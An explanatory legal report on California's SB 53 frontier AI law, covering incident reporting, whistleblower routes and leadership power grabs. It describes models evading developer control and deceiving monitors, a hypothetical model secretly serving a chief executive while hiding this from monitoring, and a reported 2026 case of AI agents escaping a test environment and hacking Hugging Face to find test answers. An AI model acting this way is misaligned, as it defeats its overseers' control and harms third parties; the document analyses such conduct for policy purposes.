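# What California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services can do with an AI insider's report

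## The law, the two agencies and the reports each receives

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law requires the companies it covers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and to report certain safety incidents to state officials. It also bars them from silencing or punishing certain safety staff who warn the authorities.

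Under SB 53, employees' warnings go to the Attorney General, and companies' own reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. The Attorney General is California's elected chief law officer and heads the state Department of Justice, which has lawyers and investigators and can sue companies on the state's behalf. Cal OES, whose director is appointed by the governor, plans for and coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines in SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken a law.

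### Whom the law binds and what they must publish

SB 53 applies to developers of very large foundation models. A foundation model, in the statute's definition, is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the elementary calculations of a computer. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, then sorts companies into two tiers:

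- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has started to train one. A company can therefore come under the law before the model is finished.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. Other companies have very likely met the definitions since. The definitions may also change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update them. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is hard when the test is how much computing power a company used.

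The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the revenue test, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model and giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their objection was reasonable, and the expert group whose report the bill drew on had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer's size.

Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Each must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, among them how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models against theft (including by insiders) and handles risks from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.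 It must also follow the framework, so an employee who sees a large developer ignoring its own published procedure is witnessing a violation of California law.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report is a short list of facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

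### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Two definitions decide most of what an insider or a company can usefully report. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model, whether development, storage, use or deployment, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. All of the harm has to come from a single incident, in which the model does one of these things:

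- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute then excludes risks from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, somewhere other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and risks of harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

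These thresholds are high. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, and that hundreds of deaths might not either if they came at different times and through separate channels. It also notes that the second item on the list excludes any cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs the model to commit, however large.

A critical safety incident is an event of one of four kinds:

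1. Someone without authorization gets access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Whoever has them can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
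4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the fourth kind can occur without anyone coming to harm. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers and injures no one is therefore unlikely to qualify, unless it also deceived its developer or did enormous damage. When OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, the state said the episode did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

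SB 53 put its rules for companies in the Business and Professions Code and its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, and their definitions differ slightly. The Labor Code definitions refer to foundation models, with no minimum computing power, although the employer must still be a frontier developer. They also cover the theft of model weights when it causes only property damage. A company may therefore have no duty to report a theft that cost somebody money but hurt nobody, even though that theft counts in deciding which of its employees the whistleblower rules protect.

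The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". How many people that includes will be uncertain until a court rules. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, read narrowly, the definition might cover only the safety team, or only those on the team who handle catastrophic risk. Read broadly, it might cover everyone with some responsibility for information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. The institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are likely covered. That seems a fair reading of the definition, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career on it would want more certainty.

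### The three kinds of report

| Report | Sender | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee report | A covered employee of any frontier developer | The Attorney General, or another protected recipient | At any time |
| Critical safety incident report | Any frontier developer; members of the public may also send one | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery, for developers |
| Internal-use summary | A large frontier developer | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |

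An incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Cal OES must review the reports that developers send and may review those from the public. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

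The internal-use summary covers models that a company runs for its own purposes, including ones it has not released. Transparency reports don't cover unreleased models, because a company must issue one only when it deploys a model to outsiders. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, justifies the summaries on the grounds that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The summaries are confidential, and all three kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

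Companies report incidents to Cal OES, most of which have already done harm, and summarize their own assessments of internal use. They have no general duty to report dangers. If a company's staff believe that a model about to go on sale could help someone make a biological weapon, and management disagrees, no provision requires the company to tell the state about the disagreement, but the state will learn of it if an employee reports it.

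### Where an employee can safely report

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for a disclosure, or to prevent one by policy or contract. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things. Either the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or the developer has violated SB 53's rules for companies. The section protects disclosures to these recipients:

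- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with the authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can raise such concerns anonymously. Newspapers and the general public are not on the list. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the one in Washington. The first doubt is justified, but the second is weaker because the same act orders the Attorney General to send California's Legislature a yearly report on covered employees' disclosures, and the state could not give that order to a federal official.

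Cal OES is also missing from the list, although it receives every incident report. An older statute, California's general whistleblower law, covers some reports to Cal OES. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report to any government or law enforcement agency what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Because Cal OES is a government agency, the law protects an engineer who tells it that her company concealed a critical safety incident, whether or not she is a covered employee. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection.

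The general law requires a suspected violation, so it does not help an employee who reports only a danger. Suppose the engineer believes that a model poses a catastrophic risk but cannot point to any rule the company has broken. If she is a covered employee and tells the Attorney General, SB 53 protects her. If she sends the same warning to Cal OES, neither statute clearly protects her, because SB 53 does not list that office as a recipient. Members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES through a form, but the form does not change this. She may be able to recast the danger as a breach of the company's framework, which will often be possible with a large developer, but the Attorney General is the safer recipient. A covered employee can also use the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General's office already runs under section 1102.7.

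Both laws protect only employees, so contractors have less protection. Many of the outside testers whom companies hire to probe their models for dangerous behavior are therefore not covered. However, the Institute for Law & AI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee.

The trade associations opposed to SB 53 argued that a new whistleblower law was unnecessary because existing law already covered AI companies. They said existing law was also clear because it was tied to illegal acts, whereas people can disagree in good faith about what counts as a "substantial danger". The expert report behind the bill had already given a counterexample, in which a company releases a model without following its own safety policy. This creates a risk but may not break any law.

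### How incident reports moved to Cal OES

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, was far more demanding. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models. The Legislature passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it that September. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", though he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

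He then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust but Verify* how SB 53 applies this approach: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the means to check. They add that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

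The bill expanded and narrowed several times before it became law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the April 2025 version contained only a plan for a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections, which then covered every employee of a developer. In July Wiener added the transparency rules and incident reporting. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis for its July 16 hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that all incident reports were then to go to the Attorney General. That version also protected contractors. Under it, a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack could create a catastrophic risk, and the harm could arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident.

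By September 5 most of that was gone. Incident reports now went to Cal OES, "employee" had become "covered employee", and a cyberattack counted only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The list of protected recipients hardly changed, which probably explains why Cal OES is not on it. In July the list named the one state office that was to receive everything, and nobody added Cal OES when the incident reports moved there.

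It is not publicly known who asked for the September changes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reports that Wiener said he could not recall the details, and that his office declined to name the people and organizations involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and about employees abusing the protections, and that the sponsors had looked for a balance. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, who had supported an early draft, complained that an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would do.

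Her complaint about the high threshold is fair, but the employee needs only reasonable cause, which is well short of proof. A covered employee can also warn of a catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone, so the Public Press overstates the law's limits when it says that SB 53 offers no protection before harm occurs. The requirement of actual harm applies to most of the incidents that companies must report, not to employees' disclosures.

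The Assembly passed the final bill 59 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). On September 18, 2026, after a run of incidents with rogue AI systems, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on November 18 and are not yet law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists several of them, including wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

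## Whether a warning about a power grab by company leaders is protected

A leadership power grab is an attempt by a company's executives or directors to use its models to gain power they have no legitimate claim to. For example, a chief executive might have a model trained to serve her personally, or use a model to break into a competitor's computers. SB 53 has no provision about this. An employee who wants to report it has to show that the facts fall under rules that legislators wrote for other dangers, mainly weapons, models that escape human control, and companies that hide what they know.

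Legislators had heard of this risk. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that those who control powerful systems may use them to "suppress dissent, spread propaganda and disinformation". The analysis lists this under "systemic risks", which the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

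SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for companies. In both cases, she needs only reasonable cause for her belief. If SB 53 doesn't protect her, she can still rely on the general whistleblower law.

### The danger route

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must threaten mass casualties or enormous property damage, so loss of political freedom does not count. A plan by executives to use a model to take over a state government might pose such a risk if it involved an armed attack, but not if it would hurt no one, however likely it was to succeed.

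An employee who warns of financial harm has only a slightly stronger claim to protection. SB 53's rules for companies define property as "tangible or intangible", so a court might count a rival's stolen model weights. A fall in the rival's share price does not count, even a fall of tens of billions of dollars. The whistleblower section also requires a danger to public health or safety, and a billion-dollar theft could be a catastrophic risk without endangering anyone's health. Courts must construe the act liberally, and a judge might decide that public safety includes safety from enormous thefts, but an employee can't rely on that.

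The condition about human oversight is the hardest for a power grab to meet. The definition counts the listed crimes and cyberattacks only if the model commits them without meaningful human oversight, but in a power grab someone is using the model on purpose. If the Institute for Law & AI is right that the definition leaves out every such crime that a person directs, it excludes most power grabs by company leaders.

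This reading can reasonably be disputed, because the statute refers to oversight, intervention and supervision, and giving an order is not obviously any of these. Suppose an executive tells a team of AI agents to get hold of a rival's plans, leaves them to work for three days and looks only at the result. She directed the attack but arguably did not supervise it. No employee can know in advance whether a court would accept this argument, and it fails if the executive watches the agents closely.

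The other two parts of the definition do not have this condition. If a model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon, it does not matter who asked, so a report that executives were developing such a weapon could qualify. A model can also create a catastrophic risk by evading the control of "its frontier developer or user". A model that secretly obeys a single executive may be evading the control of both the company and its customers. The company could reply that a chief executive's control is the company's control. That reply is weaker if the chief executive hid the project from the board, and it does not address the loss of control by customers, who are also users. The employee would still have to describe an incident that could foreseeably cause harm on the required scale.

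The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" matters when company leaders work with federal officials. Sophie Luskin, writing in Tech Policy Press, objects that lawful federal activity can be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, shortly before the exclusion entered the bill.

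A report about an illegal federal program could still qualify, since the exclusion covers only lawful activity. But an engineer who sees only a small part of a classified project would find it hard to tell whether the whole project is legal. It is also unclear whether a company's own work under a federal contract counts as the government's activity. Under a separate clause, the act does not apply wherever it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of such a contract.

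The danger route therefore covers some violent power grabs and very few others.

### The violation route

An employee who reports a violation needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a rule. She does not have to show that anyone is in danger. Leaders seeking power could break several rules.

The topics that a large developer's framework must cover include three that directly affect what leaders can do with a model: internal governance, the security of unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers, and catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. If a framework promises that two named officials will approve every change to an unreleased model, and the chief executive orders a change without their approval, the company has violated SB 53, even if the change was harmless.

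Much depends on what the company wrote in its framework, because the bill does not prescribe any particular standards, as the Assembly committee's analysis stresses. A framework that promises only "appropriate" controls gives an employee little to point to. Leaders could also relax the framework before acting, although they would have to publish and justify the change. And a framework by definition covers only catastrophic risk. If a company promises in another document never to use its models for political ends, breaking that promise does not violate the framework rule.

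SB 53 bans frontier developers of every size from making false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Leaders who try to keep a power grab secret are most likely to break this part of the law, because they will have to explain to somebody what their models are doing.

Employees of smaller frontier developers have fewer grounds for claiming protection. SB 53 does not require their companies to have a framework, so a power grab would violate little in the law apart from its ban on false statements.

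### The general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, covers reports of a suspected violation of law and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. It applies whether or not the employee works on safety and whether or not a human directed the model. It is therefore often the better protection for employees who report leaders for misusing a model, since leaders will find it hard to seize much power without committing fraud, bribery, computer crime or some other offense.

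SB 53 also made the general law more useful by turning a large developer's breach of its framework, previously only a broken promise, into a violation that any employee can report.

Leaders who use a company's models for their own ends may also be breaching their duty to the company and its shareholders. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline takes reports of such breaches, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) explains. However, section 1102.5 does not necessarily protect the caller. It requires a suspected violation of law, so an employee would be safer if she could also name a statute the leaders had broken.

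The trade associations that considered SB 53's whistleblower section unnecessary cited a state law on unsafe workplaces and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they described as covering dangers to public health. Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section actually protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. It could help an employee whose company's leaders were deceiving shareholders about a model, but not one who had only a danger to report.

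### Four cases

The table shows how far each kind of protection reaches in four cases.

| What the employee reports | SB 53, danger route | SB 53, violation route | General whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model secretly trained to favor the chief executive | Weak unless mass casualties are foreseeable | Good if the framework limits who can change a model | Good for the same breach |
| An executive directing a model to hack a rival | Probably fails | Only if the hack also broke the framework | Strong |
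| A false public statement about internal use | Usually fails | Strong if the statement concerns catastrophic risk or the framework | Strong for the same violation |
| Lawful but alarming political influence | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the first case, a safety evaluator at a large frontier developer finds that an unreleased model slants its advice to other managers in the chief executive's interest and hides this from the company's monitoring. She can plausibly argue that the model evades the control of its developer, but she will struggle to show the necessary harm, because slanted advice to managers does not itself kill anyone. Her position would be stronger if the company planned to run the model in power stations or weapons systems, because she could then describe an incident in which many people would die.

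The violation route suits the evaluator better, because secret training probably violates any framework with definite rules about who may alter a model. The chief executive may reply that anything she orders is authorized, so the evaluator needs a rule that also binds the chief executive.

The company may also have failed to report a critical safety incident. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count as one even if nobody is hurt, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception that appeared only in a test designed to elicit it does not count, though an evaluator would be most likely to see it in such a test. SB 53 probably protects her if she can name the commitment that the training broke.

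An engineer outside the safety team might still be a covered employee. Suppose he runs the computers on which the company trains its models, and he sees an unexplained training job from the chief executive's office. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized changes to model weights that cause a loss of property, so if his job includes preventing such changes, he could argue that he is responsible for that risk.

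If a court disagreed, he would lose the danger route altogether. The general law would still protect him if he reported the breach of the framework to the Attorney General, Cal OES or the police, but not if he reported only that the model frightened him. Before he reports anything, he should read the framework, which the company has to publish, and find the sentence that the training job contradicts. At a smaller developer, he would have to rely on some other law. If the company was selling the model to customers as impartial, that might be the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

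In the second, easier case, an executive directs a model, step by step, to break into a rival's network and copy its research. The danger route probably fails because she supervised the attack herself, and it may also fail because the loss is under $1 billion or the attack threatens nobody's safety. The July 2025 version of the bill would have removed the first problem because it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary.

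None of this matters much in practice, because breaking into computers is a crime under state and federal law. The general law protects any employee who reports the hack to the Attorney General or the police, even one who doesn't work on safety. She is less clearly protected if the executive has only talked about hacking. An agreement to commit a crime can be a crime once somebody takes a step toward it, so it helps if her report covers what people have done as well as what they have said.

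SB 53 handles the third case better than the other three. A large developer announces that every internal use of its unreleased models goes through the risk review described in its framework, but an employee knows that the chief executive's staff have been running one of these models for months without review. The violation route protects her if she is a covered employee, and the general law protects her if she is not.

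Whether SB 53 forbids a false statement depends on the statement's subject. The law does not forbid a company from falsely claiming that it never uses its models to plan political campaigns, because that claim is about neither catastrophic risk nor compliance with the framework. Other laws might forbid it, for instance if the company made the claim to deceive investors.

The company might invoke the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, guessed that bad faith would be hard to prove in court. That is more of a problem for the Attorney General than for the employee, who needs only reasonable cause for her belief. An executive who lies about her own conduct also cannot claim good faith. Another commenter worried that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say less about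 catastrophic risk. Large developers must still publish frameworks and risk summaries, but their leaders can decline to discuss internal use in interviews, which would leave an employee no false statement to report.

The fourth case is the worst for the employee. A company's leaders use an unreleased model to write millions of personalized messages supporting a ballot measure that would free the company from regulation. They disclose the spending, label the messages as the law requires and tell no lies about catastrophic risk. An employee believes that no company should have this much influence over an election. She has no deaths, property damage or violation to report, so neither SB 53 nor the general law protects her. Complaining to her manager is no safer, because both statutes require the same subject matter for internal reports. Luskin points out that California courts also let employees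 sue over firings that violate public policy, but she would have to identify the policy her firing violated, which would be difficult if everything she complained of was legal.

If she later found that the leaders had hidden some of the spending, she could report a suspected violation of campaign law, and the general law would protect her. Her protection therefore depends on whether the leaders disclosed all their spending, which has little to do with how dangerous their project is.

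### What critics think is missing

Most criticism of SB 53's whistleblower section concerns who it covers. The Public Press reports that early drafts let contractors, board members and corporate officers qualify as whistleblowers. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, had supported an early draft. Margaux Ewen, who directs its whistleblower program, told the newspaper that narrowing the coverage threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation.

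The loss of coverage for board members matters particularly in a power grab by company leaders. A director may be the first outsider to learn that a chief executive has been keeping a model for herself, and a director who is not also an employee has no protection under either law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* contrasts California's approach with the European Union's whistleblower directive, which covers board members, shareholders, suppliers and unpaid advisers. The directive also protects people who go public when other channels fail.

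According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Newsom's expert group treated whether to cover contractors as an open question and warned that wider coverage would cost companies more. The Public Press overstates the group's position when it claims that the group recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

Contractors may do better in court than the law's text suggests. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two businesses as joint employers of one worker. The firm suggests that AI developers make sure their contractors and service providers also follow the whistleblower rules. This is cautious advice to employers and doesn't guarantee that contractors are protected.

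Critics also object to the high threshold of harm. The Institute for Law & AI calls the requirement of more than 50 deaths unprecedented and notes that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads and found that those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Luskin prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would cover contractors and former employees and has no threshold of deaths or dollars.

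These are good criticisms, but lowering the threshold would do little for someone reporting a power grab. An employee who fears that an election will be unfair cannot point to any deaths, so she would not be protected even if the threshold were one death instead of 51. To protect her, legislators would have to recognize a new kind of harm, such as the use of a frontier model to gain unlawful or unaccountable power, and define it narrowly enough to exclude ordinary lobbying. Removing the condition about human oversight would be simpler, and would bring large crimes that a leader directs back within the danger route.

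### The reasons legislators gave

The Assembly committee wrote that the later amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the removal of contractors and the exclusion of federal activity among the changes. At the hearing on September 11, 2025, Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and with stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He did not say who had wanted which change.

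The committee explained why the bill covers the dangers it does. The expert group had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI models add beyond what older technologies already made possible. The committee thought one new danger was that models could commit crimes with little or no human prompting. This may be why the definition leaves out crimes that people direct, which people have always committed and other laws already forbid. That reasoning works well for the executive who hacks a rival, since the general law protects whoever reports her, but less well for an employee who sees leaders acquiring a dangerous capability before they have broken any law.

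The sponsors had made a broader argument in the spring, in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. They wrote that safety hazards in established industries usually violate some existing rule, so employees can report them under existing law. AI companies, they argued, face so few rules that an employee may see something dangerous that is legal. The same argument could apply to political influence, but the Legislature extended protection only to warnings about physical and financial catastrophes.

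At the September hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, defended the whistleblower section by arguing that bad actors would not "raise their hand" and identify themselves. This is a strong reason to protect people who report power grabs, because the leaders involved control what the company tells the state. Wiener told the Public Press that protecting reports of practices that may be legal was "a very bold new step." The newspaper wrote that laws in other industries had done this for years. The step was new for AI companies in California, but laws in other industries had already gone further.

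### Whether 2026 changed anything

No amendment appears to have changed these rules. In November 2025 Wiener told the Public Press that he had no plans to update SB 53. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) lists only the 2025 act as the source of the definitions, and FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2026) dates the section's last update to January 1, 2026.

Pressure to change SB 53 grew over the summer, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked the state to toughen the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted it to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). Pho reported that Wiener said in September it was a mistake that the law had not covered the hack.

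The year's legislative session ended soon afterward, with a September 30 deadline for Newsom to sign bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Most California bills signed in September take effect the following January 1, so an employee who plans to report in 2027 should check the text again. The recommendations from Newsom's September order to state agencies could also help insiders indirectly if they become law. They would require companies to report more kinds of incident, and employees could safely disclose the violation if their leaders concealed one.

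## What happens when a report arrives

SB 53 sets out in detail who may report and what, but it gives officials few instructions for handling a report. The Attorney General's office takes most of its procedure from an older law about a telephone hotline, while Cal OES has had to work out most of its own.

### The Attorney General's hotline

A covered employee can reach the Attorney General through the state's whistleblower hotline, 1-800-952-5225. SB 53 says she "may" use the hotline and protects disclosures to the Attorney General in any form, so she could also write a letter.

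Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, which dates from 2004, sets the rules for the hotline. The Attorney General must refer each call "to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1102.7*). Officials must keep the caller's information confidential during the initial review. The section doesn't define this review or set a time limit for it, and the authority that receives the referral may decide not to investigate.

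The section also protects the state's ability to sue later. An employee's call cannot by itself start the statute of limitations, the legal time limit for bringing a case.

In practice, the hotline has served partly to refer callers elsewhere. *Dropping a Dime in California* (2010), a post on a corporate law blog, transcribed the recording callers then heard. It told employees that their employers could not punish them for reporting, directed those who had suffered retaliation to the state's Labor Commissioner, and offered to connect callers with staff if they needed to know where to report. The recording may have changed since, but the workplace notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations still lists the same number and tells employees that the Attorney General will refer their calls.

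This arrangement suits a caller whose complaint belongs to another agency. But if a company has broken SB 53, the appropriate authority is the Attorney General's own office, because nobody else can sue for the fines. Whoever answers the phone has to recognize the call as an SB 53 report and get it to the right lawyers in the same department. Neither statute includes a procedure for this. It would help for the evaluator who has found a model secretly trained to favor the chief executive to say first that she is a covered employee, and then to name the framework commitment the company has broken.

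If an insider has only a danger to report, it is unclear where the Attorney General should refer the call. Section 1102.7 was written for violations of law and breaches of duty to shareholders, investors or employees. SB 53 opened the hotline to warnings of catastrophic risk but did not change the referral rule, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General could pass the warning to Cal OES but does not have to.

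The Attorney General does not appear to have published a separate form or any guidance for AI employees. These employees will probably learn about the hotline from their employers. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights and responsibilities, either through a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year. It does not require developers to explain what the state will do with a report.

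### The Cal OES portal

Cal OES takes reports through an online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center is the state's hub for sharing information about cyber threats and coordinating the response to attacks, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to the portal, invites developers and members of the public to submit internal-use summaries and reports of critical safety incidents. The page does not mention employees' warnings about dangers that have not yet led to an incident.

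The incident form requires only a date, a brief description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 does not require a company to attach logs, describe its response or explain how it will prevent similar incidents. A company that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to, so Cal OES could be left with an account that the company no longer believes.

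An outsider will find it hardest to explain why an event qualifies, because that may depend on facts that only the developer has, such as whether a model deceived the staff monitoring it. An insider is much better placed to know those facts.

Cal OES has to review developers' reports but not those from the public, and an employee who files a report on her own behalf probably counts as a member of the public. If a company conceals an incident and one of its engineers reports it through the portal, Cal OES can leave her report unread. To be sure of reaching somebody with the power to act, she should also tell the Attorney General.

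SB 53 does not define "review" either. An official who reads a report and files it away has arguably complied. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include how to triage incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's management of AI risks for years. Cal OES could therefore adopt a stricter procedure than the statute requires, such as reading every report from an employee.

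Some incident reports may never reach Cal OES. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal standard can then satisfy California's incident rules by following it, even if it does not require reports to California. Breaking the federal standard would still violate SB 53, but state officials might have trouble finding out about the violation.

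SB 53 also doesn't require the two agencies to compare the reports they receive. Cal OES could have a company's incident report while the Attorney General has an employee's very different account of the same event. The Institute for Law & AI urges the agencies to collaborate closely, and SB 53 allows them to pass reports to other state agencies.

### No deadline and no reply

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but neither agency has a deadline for acting on the report. SB 53 does not require either agency to investigate, or to tell the person who sent a report whether anyone has read it. An employee who calls the hotline may hear nothing more and not know whether the state has dismissed her warning or is preparing a case.

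An insider who reports to her employer is entitled to more information. A large frontier developer must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report a monthly update on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken, according to the enacted text in AGORA. The company must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

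If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, there is no duty to share it with that person. This exception helps in a leadership power grab, but only to a limited extent, because it does not clearly forbid anyone from telling the accused executive. The Institute for Law & AI adds that SB 53 does not specify who should run the reporting channel, so it could be run by the company's own lawyers or even an executive whom an employee wants to report.

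SB 53 doesn't require an employee to try the internal channel first, and she can use both. If she also reports internally, the monthly updates become a record of what the company knew and what it did about it, which could be useful to the Attorney General later. But an internal report may warn the people she is accusing. When she is accusing the chief executive, that risk will usually matter more than the record, and she should probably go to the state first.

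### Whether the Hugging Face hack was reportable

The first prominent test of SB 53's incident rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, when AI agents escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The California Assembly's paper, quoting Politico, reports 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

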